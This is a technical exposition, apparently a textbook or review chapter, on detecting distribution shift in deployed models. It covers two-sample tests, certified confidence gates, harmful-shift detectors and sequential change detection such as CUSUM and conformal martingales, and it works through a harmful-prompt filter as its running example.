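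The distance is also hard to estimate. Correia and Louizos call this impractical without the two probability densities, so they instead compare distributions of scores, which are single numbers. The scores of the true labels in the target are unknown, but a classifier can compute a score for every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. This gives a bound on the lost coverage, averaged over all target levels, using only unlabelled data. They acknowledge that the bound may be fairly loose when nothing else is known about the shift.

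Lost coverage measures harm more directly than the distance between distributions does. Prinster and colleagues therefore call a shift benign if coverage holds without the prediction sets growing to include every label.

### Decisions based on the old mix

Collecting more source data does not help developers who have missed a shift. With 1,000 source prompts, the filter's measured error of 3.8% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.06 points, so the developers become more confident in a figure that is still 7.2 points too low.

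The developers may also choose the wrong model. Suppose a second filter errs on 5% of short prompts and 8% of long ones. Its error on the source data is 5.3%, so they prefer the first filter, whose error is 3.8%. But in deployment the second filter's error is 6.5% and the first filter's is 11%.

Alarm thresholds go out of date in the same way. Say the developers set the filter's cut-off so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts: 0.5% of the short ones and 5.5% of the long ones. When the mix moves to 50/50, it wrongly flags 3%. On a million harmless prompts a day, false flags rise from 10,000 to 30,000. Staff who believe the traffic is unchanged might mistake the increase for an attack, or loosen the cut-off to reduce their workload and let more harmful prompts through. If a monitor raises an alarm at each flag, tripling the chance of a false alarm on each prompt also cuts the average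 run length to a third.

A missed shift can also lead developers to combine data from different populations later. Suppose they label 1,000 deployment prompts and add them to the 1,000 source prompts, believing that both come from the same population. The combined set has the same 70/30 mix as the window that straddled the change, so it gives the same error estimate, 7.4%. They would need about 6,200 new prompts to bring the combined estimate within one point of the deployment error of 11%. The 1,000 new prompts alone would have given an unbiased estimate with a standard error of only one point.

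If the developers use the combined set as the reference for shift detection, they also make the change harder to find. The share of long prompts in the traffic is now 20 points higher than in the reference, instead of 40. Further additions shrink the gap until the monitor stops flagging the new mix, even if nobody has adjusted the filter to it.

Barber and colleagues measured the coverage of conformal prediction when the calibration data spanned a shift. In simulations of 2,000 observations, they recalibrated at every step on all the data so far, aiming for 90% coverage. When the relation between inputs and outcomes jumped twice, coverage averaged 83.5% and dropped steeply after each jump. When the relation changed gradually, coverage declined gradually and averaged 83.8%. Both were concept shifts, which reweighting by inputs cannot correct.

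Barber and colleagues then ran the same method on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Intervals meant to cover 90% of the outcomes covered 85.2%. When the researchers shuffled the records into random order, which removed any drift over time, coverage was 89.9%. They attribute the lower coverage in the original order to a period in the middle of the data when transfers were noisier.

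The loss of coverage was larger when the calibration data came from a different population. Barber and colleagues imitated an election night on which some places report early. They used 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The 90% intervals covered 74.3% of the outcomes. A deployer who calibrates on whichever labels arrive first takes a similar risk.

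The electricity and election results come from stored data with known outcomes, not from live systems that failed unnoticed. Such failures are hard to document because they go unnoticed when labels are missing, and proving them requires those labels.

### A certified gate under a new mix

Some systems act on a model's prediction only if a confidence score is high enough, and otherwise abstain or pass the case to a person. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to certify such a gate's precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct. They count the errors among the accepted predictions in a fresh labelled sample and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate. For a precision target of 90%, the gate passes if that limit is at most 10%.

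Priye and colleagues tested a certified gate under shift on CLINC, a data set of user queries that a classifier sorts by intent. Some queries are out of scope, meaning they match none of the classifier's intents. In the main evaluation pool, 6.25% of queries were out of scope. When the researchers raised this share to 30% and kept the old policy, precision fell to 75.3%, so almost a quarter of the accepted predictions were wrong. The certified maximum was a tenth, but that guarantee applied only to the original mix of queries.

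This is label shift, so the correct weights depend on whether a query is out of scope. Priye and colleagues first applied the exact weights through rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight. Precision recovered to 93.5%, but the gate accepted only 45.5% of the traffic. The study calls this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets.

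With weights estimated by a classifier, the gate accepted 68.7% of the traffic at a precision of 86.7%. The estimated weights removed more than three quarters of the shortfall in precision, but the gate still missed its target. A deployer who looked only at how much traffic the gate accepted would have preferred the estimated weights to the exact ones.

Part of the disadvantage of exact weighting probably comes from the smaller calibration sample. To raise the share of out-of-scope queries from 6.25% to 30%, rejection sampling has to discard about 84% of the in-scope queries, which leaves roughly a fifth of the original sample.

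A shift can also make certification impractical while the error is still below its limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying one of 50 groups when the permitted error is 10%. The number rises from 450 if the true error is 5% to 13,407 if it is 9%.

Priye and colleagues also tested a concept shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct predictions into errors without changing the queries. At 5% severity, recalibration on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the gate accepted 51.7% of the traffic. At 10%, the gate failed certification in every repetition.

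### Thresholds that survived a change of data

Old thresholds sometimes work well on new data. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries written by language models. One part shows the reader important sentences that the summary has probably left out. Its threshold keeps the average share of real omissions it misses to at most 15%. Another part flags sentences in the summary that the source doesn't support.

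Bedi and colleagues calibrated the omission threshold on each of five data sets and applied it unchanged to the other four. The data sets ranged from doctor-patient conversations to radiology reports and biomedical articles. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the share of missed omissions was at most 15%. The exception was a threshold calibrated on private discharge records, which missed 15.5% of the omissions in hospital-course summaries. The omission labels came from the language model GPT-5, so these rates measure agreement with its labels.

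The thresholds had a wide margin on their own data sets, where they missed between 2.1% and 10.3% of omissions, because the calibration method requires 95% confidence that the average loss is within the limit. Bedi and colleagues credit this margin for much of the successful transfer. A threshold breaches its limit only if the shift raises the loss by more than the margin. The threshold from the discharge records had a margin of 5.9 points, and its loss rose by 6.4. For the CLINC gate, precision fell almost 15 points below the target.

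Adding a margin makes the threshold stricter, so reviewers have more sentences to read even when nothing shifts. Bedi and colleagues add that the transferred thresholds were inefficient. The one from doctor–patient conversations missed 5.2% of the omissions in hospital-course summaries, about half as many as the threshold calibrated on those summaries. This miss rate is lower than the limit requires, which probably means extra reading. Bedi and colleagues still recommend recalibrating for each new setting, because the formal guarantee does not extend to new settings.

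The part that flags unsupported sentences had a smaller margin below its limit, which was also 15% but applied to the share of documents with at least one unsupported sentence left unflagged. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated it on short discharge records and tested it on long ones, that share was 17.5%, compared with 12.7% when they split the records at random. It was 8.5% when they calibrated on long records and tested on short ones. The other four data sets stayed within the limit in both directions.

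A system that handles every sentence equally well is still more likely to miss something in a longer document. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being an unflagged error, the chance of at least one such error is 9.6% in a 10-sentence summary and 18.2% in a 20-sentence summary. The omission limit applies to a fraction of the omissions in each document, which does not automatically grow with length, and the limit held in every length test. How the developers define the loss can therefore affect whether a change in length breaches a guarantee.

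## Comparing a batch of deployment inputs with the source data

Developers who suspect a shift can collect a batch of deployment inputs and compare it with the source data, without labelling anything. The standard tool is a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and it summarises the difference between them in one number, the statistic. If the statistic exceeds a threshold that chance differences rarely reach, the test raises an alarm. At the 5% level, it raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where the distribution has not changed. The power of the test is its probability of raising an alarm when the distribution has changed.

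### How many prompts a test needs

The easiest case is one in which the filter's developers already know that they should watch length. They count the long prompts in a window of source data and in an equally large window of deployment data. To detect a change in the share of long prompts from p to q with 80% power at the 5% level, each window needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

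prompts. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors at which the test raises an alarm, and the 0.84 is the extra distance that gives 80% power.

| Long prompts after the change | Filter's true error | Prompts needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 4.0% | 14,700 |
| 15% | 4.7% | 680 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 200 |
| 50% | 11% | 17 |

The formula is only approximate for windows as small as 17, but halving the size of a change still roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. A larger source sample helps up to a point. With 1,000 source prompts, the developers need about 560 deployment prompts to detect the rise to 15%, and with unlimited source data they would still need 400. With 100 prompts in each window, they would miss that rise about four times in five, so a test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the traffic is stable.

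In very large windows, by contrast, the test can detect shifts too small to matter. With a million prompts in each window, it can detect a rise from 10% to 10.12%, which changes the filter's error by 0.02 percentage points.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Developers often don't know where to set the cutoff between short and long prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test checks every possible cutoff. It takes one number per input, such as a prompt's length or the filter's harmfulness score, and for each value z, compares the share of source inputs at or below z with the share of deployment inputs at or below z. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. When short prompts fall from 90% of the filter's traffic to 50%, the gap is largest at the boundary between short and long prompts, so D is about 0.4.

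For n source inputs and m deployment inputs, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(n · m)). This formula works for any continuous feature, whatever its distribution. With 1,000 source prompts and 100 deployment prompts, it gives 0.14, far below 0.4.

Searching for the line makes the KS test less sensitive. With 680 prompts in each window, the threshold is 0.074, but a rise in long prompts from 10% to 15% produces a true gap of only 0.05. The KS test would detect this rise a little over a third of the time, while developers who knew where to draw the line would detect it 80% of the time.

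To monitor several features, developers can run one KS test on each. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce an average of one false alarm per batch if no feature had shifted. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm per batch at or below 5%, even if the features are related.

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. Suppose that 10% of prompts are long, 10% contain code, and the two are unrelated, so 1% are both. Later, all the long prompts contain code and none of the short ones do. Prompts that are both now make up 10% of the traffic, so a filter that performs poorly on long code could make many more errors. But the shares of long prompts and prompts with code are both still 10%, so neither test has a change to detect.

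### A classifier as a test

The source-target classifier that estimates density ratios can also test for covariate shift, using any combination of features. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split each sample in half, train the classifier on the first halves and measure its accuracy on the second halves. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. A binomial test, which treats each prediction as a fair coin toss, gives the threshold above which the accuracy indicates a shift.

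For the filter, the best rule based on length guesses "deployment" for long prompts and "source" for short ones. After the move to 50/50, this rule is right for 90% of source prompts and 50% of deployment prompts, or 70% overall. After a rise to only 15% long prompts, it is right 52.5% of the time. Even if the classifier learns the rule perfectly, detecting such a small advantage over chance with 80% power takes about 2,500 prompts in each window, because half the prompts go to training and the threshold for beating a coin toss is conservative.

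With few examples, the classifier may learn nothing and miss a large shift. Its advantage is that it shows what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues rank the deployment inputs by how confidently the classifier labels them as deployment data, so that a person can inspect the highest-ranked ones.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs without training anything. It requires a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is high when two inputs are similar. Rabanser and colleagues use k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. The squared statistic is

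MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 · average k between source and target.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, a source input resembles target inputs as much as it resembles other source inputs, and the terms of MMD² cancel on average. With a crude kernel that equals 1 for two prompts in the same length class and 0 otherwise, two source prompts match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two target prompts with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a source and a target prompt with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the less common length class rises from 10% to only 15% of prompts, instead of 50%, MMD² is only 0.005.

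The developers choose the threshold with a permutation test. They pool the two samples, relabel the inputs "source" and "target" at random, and recompute the statistic. They repeat this many times to see what values chance alone produces, then set the threshold above 95% of those values.

MMD can detect the change in the code example. Four groups of prompts, defined by length and the presence of code, each change their share by 9 percentage points. If the kernel equals 1 for two prompts in the same group and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 4 × 0.09² = 0.032. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it detects any change in the inputs. How much data it needs depends heavily on the kernel. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that distances between raw images reveal little about what the images show. They describe an alternative that closely resembles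 the classifier test. It uses part of the data to learn a kernel that separates the samples, then runs the test on the rest.

MMD is also slow, because it compares every pair of inputs. Two windows of 1,000 inputs contain about two million pairs.

### Why power falls with dimension and with the share affected

Testing extra features that haven't changed makes a change harder to detect. If length is one of 32 features and the developers apply the Bonferroni correction, they need about 1,400 prompts in each window to detect the rise to 15%, twice as many as before. With 1,000 features they need about 2,100. The number of prompts needed grows this slowly when one feature captures the whole change. If the change is spread over many features, each may change too little for its own test to detect.

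In MMD, unchanged features add noise to the distances between inputs. Suppose every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of one feature moves by 1. With only that feature, the average squared distance between a source input and a target input rises from 2 to 3. With 1,000 features, it rises from 2,000 to 2,001. Developers therefore usually reduce images and text to a few dozen numbers before testing.

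Power also falls when only some of the inputs have shifted. If a fraction a of the traffic comes from a new distribution and the rest from the old one, every gap between source and target is multiplied by a, and the required sample grows by roughly 1/a². A rise in long prompts to 15% is equivalent to an eighth of the traffic moving to the 50/50 mix, which is why detecting it takes about 40 times as many prompts as detecting the full move.

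Wang, Xu and Tang (2024), in *Half-KFN*, propose a statistic for detecting shift when only a few inputs have shifted. For each source input, they find the inputs with the same predicted class whose predicted probabilities are farthest from its own. The statistic is the share of these farthest neighbours that come from the target sample. A small group of shifted inputs hardly affects an average over all pairs, but its members tend to be the farthest neighbours of many source inputs.

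### *Failing Loudly* and its 2026 reproduction

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these tests on modern image classifiers. They used two data sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and altered the test images in ten ways. These included adding noise, rotating and zooming, adding adversarial perturbations designed to fool the classifier, and removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the change, applied it to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. They also compared several ways of reducing the images to fewer numbers, including an untrained autoencoder (a compression network with random weights) and the ten class probabilities that the image classifier produces.

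| Test | Shifts detected with 10 images | With 100 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| Source-target classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% |

The simple method in the first row performed best overall, which surprised the researchers because the Bonferroni correction is so cautious. It also needs little extra computation, since a deployed classifier already computes the probabilities. However, Cobb and Van Looveren argue that it may miss shifts in information that did not help to separate the classes in the source data, because the model's outputs discard that information.

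Shifts were harder to detect when they affected a smaller share of the images, by about as much as theory predicts. With 100 images, the best method detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image, 53% of those that affected half and 25% of those that affected a tenth. It detected weak noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

The tests also detected a shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, which most users treat as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This shift did not harm the classifier.

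In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of this benchmark at Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. They repeated KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, which supports the original measurements. Average detection rates obscure large differences between types of shift. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the KS tests detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%, because the perturbations barely change the distribution of pixel values.

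Pullu and colleagues then applied the tests to a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. They left the features unchanged and added an artificial outcome column, which they changed partway through the table. The experiment therefore measures whether a test can detect a change in the joint distribution of features and outcomes, not a pure covariate shift. They compared each of 50 consecutive blocks of the table with a fixed reference sample.

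KS tests on each column raised an alarm in every block, before and after the change. Two columns held identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, and these differed between the reference sample and the blocks because of how the researchers had drawn the rows. The identifiers produced a gap of about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the real change. Developers can avoid this failure by removing identifier columns or drawing both samples the same way.

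Ordinary MMD also failed, raising alarms in 98% of the unchanged blocks. A faster approximation called random Fourier features worked. It replaces the comparison of all pairs of rows with an average over 200 random functions of each row, so it could use all 2.75 million rows in a block, while ordinary MMD was limited to 3,000. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of the outcomes across the table, the approximation raised an alarm in 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. It did not detect changes that flipped less than 0.6% of the outcomes. These rates come from a single run of each scenario, and the researchers set the threshold using some of the same unchanged blocks on which they measured false alarms.

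### Tests aimed at harmful shift

These tests detect changes in the inputs, but they don't measure whether those changes harm a model's performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside hospital sites differed greatly from the source data, but the model's performance fell substantially at only one site.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed an early test for harmful changes, the Detectron. It relies on the idea that a model's answers are trustworthy where the training data leave little room for any other answer. The procedure has three steps:

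1. Train a new classifier of the same kind as the deployed model. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new, unlabelled batch. Disagreeing on the whole batch earns less than one correct training answer, so the classifier disagrees only where this costs it almost nothing.
2. Remove the inputs on which it disagreed and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total. The statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with the deployed model.
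3. Repeat the first two steps on 100 batches of unseen source data. Raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of them.

The two goals conflict when the new batch resembles the source data, because a classifier that labels the training data correctly will tend to give similar answers on similar inputs. It can easily disagree on a batch that lies where the training data provide little information.

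Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs whose creators tried to follow the original CIFAR-10 procedure. The shift is subtle, but classifiers make noticeably more mistakes on the new images. At the 5% significance level, the Detectron detected the shift in 37% of batches of 10 images, 54% of batches of 20 and 83% of batches of 50. A variant that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are detected it in 92% of the 50-image batches, compared with 4% to 74% for existing methods. Among those methods, KS tests on class probabilities detected 12%, while a classifier test and an MMD test with a learned kernel did no better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

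Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the deployed model comes from an "underspecified" class of functions. If too many alternative models fit the training data, the new classifiers disagree with the deployed model as easily on source batches as on deployment batches, so comparing the two does not reveal the shift. The researchers saw this happen when they trained the classifiers for too long. The test also fails if too few alternatives fit, because the new classifiers then cannot disagree with the deployed model even where it is wrong.

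The results have also proved hard to repeat. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) reports a new run of the Detectron on CIFAR-10.1. With the original weight on disagreement, it detected no shifts at any of the three batch sizes, and a version with varied weights detected the shift only 10% of the time with 50 images. Judging by the reported standard errors, each setting was run about ten times, so the figures are rough, but chance cannot explain the difference between 83% and zero. The training details probably matter a great deal.

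Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the Detectron's training loss can be lowest for the wrong classifier, even with unlimited data. To encourage disagreement, the loss rewards the classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all the other classes, although predicting any one of them would count as disagreement. With five classes, each alternative gets a quarter of the reward, so on inputs that occur in both samples, the classifier may agree with the deployed model even when the reward for disagreeing is almost four times the reward for agreeing.

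Marchant and colleagues replaced this loss with one that only lowers the probability of the deployed model's answer. They compared the two losses on heart-disease records with five severity levels, measuring the probability that a shifted batch scores higher than an unshifted one, which is 0.5 for a test no better than chance. The new loss raised this probability from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20.

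The Detectron also needs the training data at deployment, which privacy rules may forbid, and requires training new models for each batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. They train the deployed model so that its last layer represents a range of plausible answers. For each batch, they draw many sets of answers from this range and record the highest rate of disagreement with the model's usual answers. On CIFAR-10.1, D3M detected 40%, 45% and 74% of batches of 10, 20 and 50 images. This is slightly worse than the Detectron at the two larger sizes, and the comparison probably overstates D3M's relative performance, because its false-alarm limit was 10%, whereas the Detectron figures beside it are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported for 5%.

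D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on heart-disease batches of 50. Its results on hospital records were more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later half-year periods. The patients' data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell and D3M seldom raised an alarm.

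The newest of these tests is CALD, the detector for pretrained tabular models in *When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026). It briefly adjusts the model's final layers to change its predictions on the new batch while keeping its predictions correct on a fixed set of labelled source examples, the anchor set. If the batch resembles the source data, changing these predictions makes the anchor predictions worse. There is less interference when the batch has shifted, so the anchor loss ends up lower. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is unusually low compared with K trial runs on source batches.

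CALD matched or outperformed the existing detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of trial runs, so the limit is 6% at the 5% level with 99 runs. This guarantee requires developers to fix all settings in advance. It does not cover the main comparison, because the researchers chose learning rates using data they knew had shifted. The theorem that the anchor loss falls under shift applies only to severe shifts, and its condition was not met on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it.

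Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, take a more direct approach, reproducing the observed shift on old labelled data and measuring the model's performance there. This requires knowing what caused the shift. For example, recorded prompt length might rise because people are writing longer prompts, or because a software fault is duplicating text before it reaches the filter. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance.

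### Repeating the test every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. Developers who compare each day's prompts with a fresh source sample at the 5% level will get a false alarm every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Teams usually compare each day's inputs with the same source sample, so false alarms come in clusters. Suppose the long-run share of long prompts is 10%, but the 1,000 source prompts happen to include 125 long ones. A test on 10,000 deployment prompts will then raise an alarm on about 96% of days, although nothing has changed. With a more typical source sample, the same test might raise no alarms for months.

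Testing more often with overlapping windows makes the false-alarm rate even harder to predict. If the window holds the most recent 500 prompts and the developers test after each new one, consecutive tests share 499 deployment prompts. Cobb and Van Looveren explain that if one test stays below its threshold, the next probably will too. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate per test was orders of magnitude below the nominal rate. The threshold was therefore much stricter than intended, which reduced the detectors' power.

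For a fixed number of tests, a Bonferroni correction limits the total false-alarm rate but requires more prompts. Thirty daily tests with a total false-alarm rate of 5% need about 1,400 prompts in each window, instead of 680, to detect the rise to 15%. The correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so it doesn't work for a monitor with no end date. Such a monitor needs a sequential test, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which limits false alarms over the whole stream while checking continuously.

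## Detecting an abrupt change in a stream

The standard theory of sequential tests assumes that inputs are drawn independently, from P_source before a single changepoint τ and from P_target from τ onward.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure in 1954 for industrial quality control. Its standard form requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Each input x adds ln w(x), the logarithm of its density ratio, to the evidence for a change. For the filter, whose share of long prompts jumps from 10% to 50%, a long prompt adds ln 5 = 1.61 and a short one adds ln 0.556 = −0.59. The average contribution per prompt is therefore 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.37 before the change and 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 after it.

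A plain running total would stand at about −368 after 1,000 prompts of the old mix, and it would take some 720 prompts of the new mix to bring it back to zero. Page's procedure avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln w(x_n)), with W_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold b. Suppose b is 9.9. Starting from zero, one long prompt raises the total to 1.61, a second raises it to 3.22, and a short one lowers it to 2.63. Seven long prompts in a row would trigger an alarm. A monitor that looked at each prompt separately could never reach 9.9, because a long prompt adds only 1.61.

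Resetting the total to zero discards old evidence that the traffic was normal, which has no bearing on whether it has changed since. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that this total, W_n, equals the largest total that any possible starting point would give. When CUSUM raises an alarm, the last time the total was zero is therefore an estimate of when the change began, and developers can start their target sample there.

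Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a simulated stream whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it occurred with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1. The run was lucky, since a standard approximation for a threshold of 2 gives an average detection delay of about 250 observations and a false alarm about every 1,000.

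### The Shiryaev–Roberts sum

CUSUM uses only the most likely starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all of them, using the density ratios themselves instead of their logarithms:

R_n = Σ w(x_k) · w(x_{k+1}) · … · w(x_n), summed over k = 1, …, n.

The monitor doesn't need to store the whole stream, because R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) · w(x_n), starting from R_0 = 0.

While nothing has changed, w(x) averages 1, so the sum R_n rises by 1 per observation on average. The expected value of R_n at a false alarm therefore equals the average run length, which is the expected number of observations up to that alarm. If the alarm threshold is 20,000, the average run length must be at least 20,000.

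The same guarantee holds for CUSUM with a threshold of ln 20,000, or about 9.9. When CUSUM reaches that threshold, one term of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum is at least 20,000, so the sum is too, and CUSUM can't raise its alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

### The shortest possible delay

How fast a monitor can react depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is the average evidence per observation after the change:

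D = E_target[ln w(X)].

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the filter it is the 0.51 calculated above. The classical result is that the best achievable delay is about

ln(average run length) / D.

The evidence grows by D per observation and has to reach the logarithm of the average run length, so the detection delay is about that logarithm divided by D. Xie and colleagues report that no procedure can improve on this delay as the run length becomes very large, and that both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts achieve it. With an average run length of 20,000, the filter's monitor would need about 9.9 / 0.51 = 19 prompts to detect the change.

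For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean jumps from 0 to μ, ln w(x) = μx − μ²/2. After the jump, x averages μ, so D = μ²/2.

| Jump in the mean | KL divergence | Delay from the formula | Average delay of a CUSUM tuned to the run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 79 | about 55 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 1,980 | about 730 |

In the formula, a jump one-fifth the size takes 25 times as long to detect, because D depends on the square of the jump.

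The last column comes from the same standard approximation. Its delays are lower than the formula's because the formula is accurate only for very long run lengths and overstates the delay most when the jump is small. The threshold of 9.9 guarantees a run length of at least 20,000, but for a jump of 0.1 the actual run length would be about 4.5 million. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, call the guarantee very conservative for CUSUM and suggest finding a lower threshold by simulation. Developers who do this can detect small jumps much sooner at the run length they want.

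### Betting on ranks when the distributions are unknown

Deployers rarely know either distribution. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) describes the assumptions behind CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts as very strong, and a wrong guess about the new distribution can prevent them from detecting the change. If the filter's developers set up CUSUM to detect a rise to 50% long prompts but the share rises only to 15%, each prompt adds an average of 0.15 × 1.61 − 0.85 × 0.59 = −0.26, so the total keeps falling back to zero. This CUSUM works reliably only if the share rises above about 27%.

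Conformal test martingales do not require either distribution. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes them as a way of gambling against the hypothesis that all observations come from the same distribution. The monitor first gives each input a score, such as the length of the prompt. It then calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of inputs so far with a higher score:

p_n = (number of scores above the nth + θ_n × number equal to it) / n,

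where the count of equal scores includes the nth itself and θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the newest input is equally likely to have any rank among those seen so far. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is independent of the earlier p-values. This is true for any source distribution, so the monitor doesn't need to know what normal traffic looks like.

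The next step is a bet. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each input, chooses a betting function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Once the p-value is known, f(p) multiplies the gambler's wealth. A suitable bet for the filter pays 5 if p is at most 0.1 and 0.556 otherwise. The game is fair while nothing has changed, since 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1. If long prompts become more common, more than a tenth of the p-values fall below 0.1, and the wealth can grow. After n inputs it is

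S_n = f(p_1) · f(p_2) · … · f(p_n).

This product is the test martingale. Its expected value stays at 1 while nothing has changed, and Ville's inequality limits how often it can become large:

P(S_n ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1, and the chance of finishing with c is at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

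The payoffs of 5 and 0.556 are the filter's density ratios. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman derive such bets for known pairs of distributions. If the mean of a normal distribution jumps by μ, the bet is f(p) = exp(μz − μ²/2), where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. While nothing has changed, the resulting martingale behaves exactly like the product of the true density ratios, so the developers can reuse thresholds for ordinary CUSUM. A wrong guess about the new distribution may delay or prevent the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

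Developers can also spread their wealth over several bets. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which divides the initial wealth equally between betting on low p-values, betting on high ones and not betting. At each step it redistributes 1% of the total wealth equally among the three.

Vovk and colleagues tested this strategy on models trained to predict the quality of white wines. The monitor first read 1,000 white wines that the model had not been trained on, then a stream of red ones. They ran 1,000 simulations with an alarm threshold of 100. The delay depended heavily on the score:

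| Score | Median delay, in red wines |
|---|---|
| Distance from the wine's measurements to the nearest training example | 29 |
| Signed prediction error of a neural network | 55 |
| Signed prediction error of a random forest | 70 |
| Absolute prediction error of a support vector model | 720 |

The fastest score uses no quality labels, so it would work for a deployer who has only inputs. It detects any covariate shift that moves inputs away from the training data, including harmless ones. Scores based on prediction errors need labels and may miss a covariate shift that the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model does not need retraining in that case.

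Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain how a score can slow detection. The KL divergence between the old and new scores can't exceed the divergence between the old and new inputs, and the two are equal only if the score preserves all the information in the density ratio. If a score retains a quarter of the divergence, the best achievable delay is four times as long.

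### Never a false alarm, or only rarely

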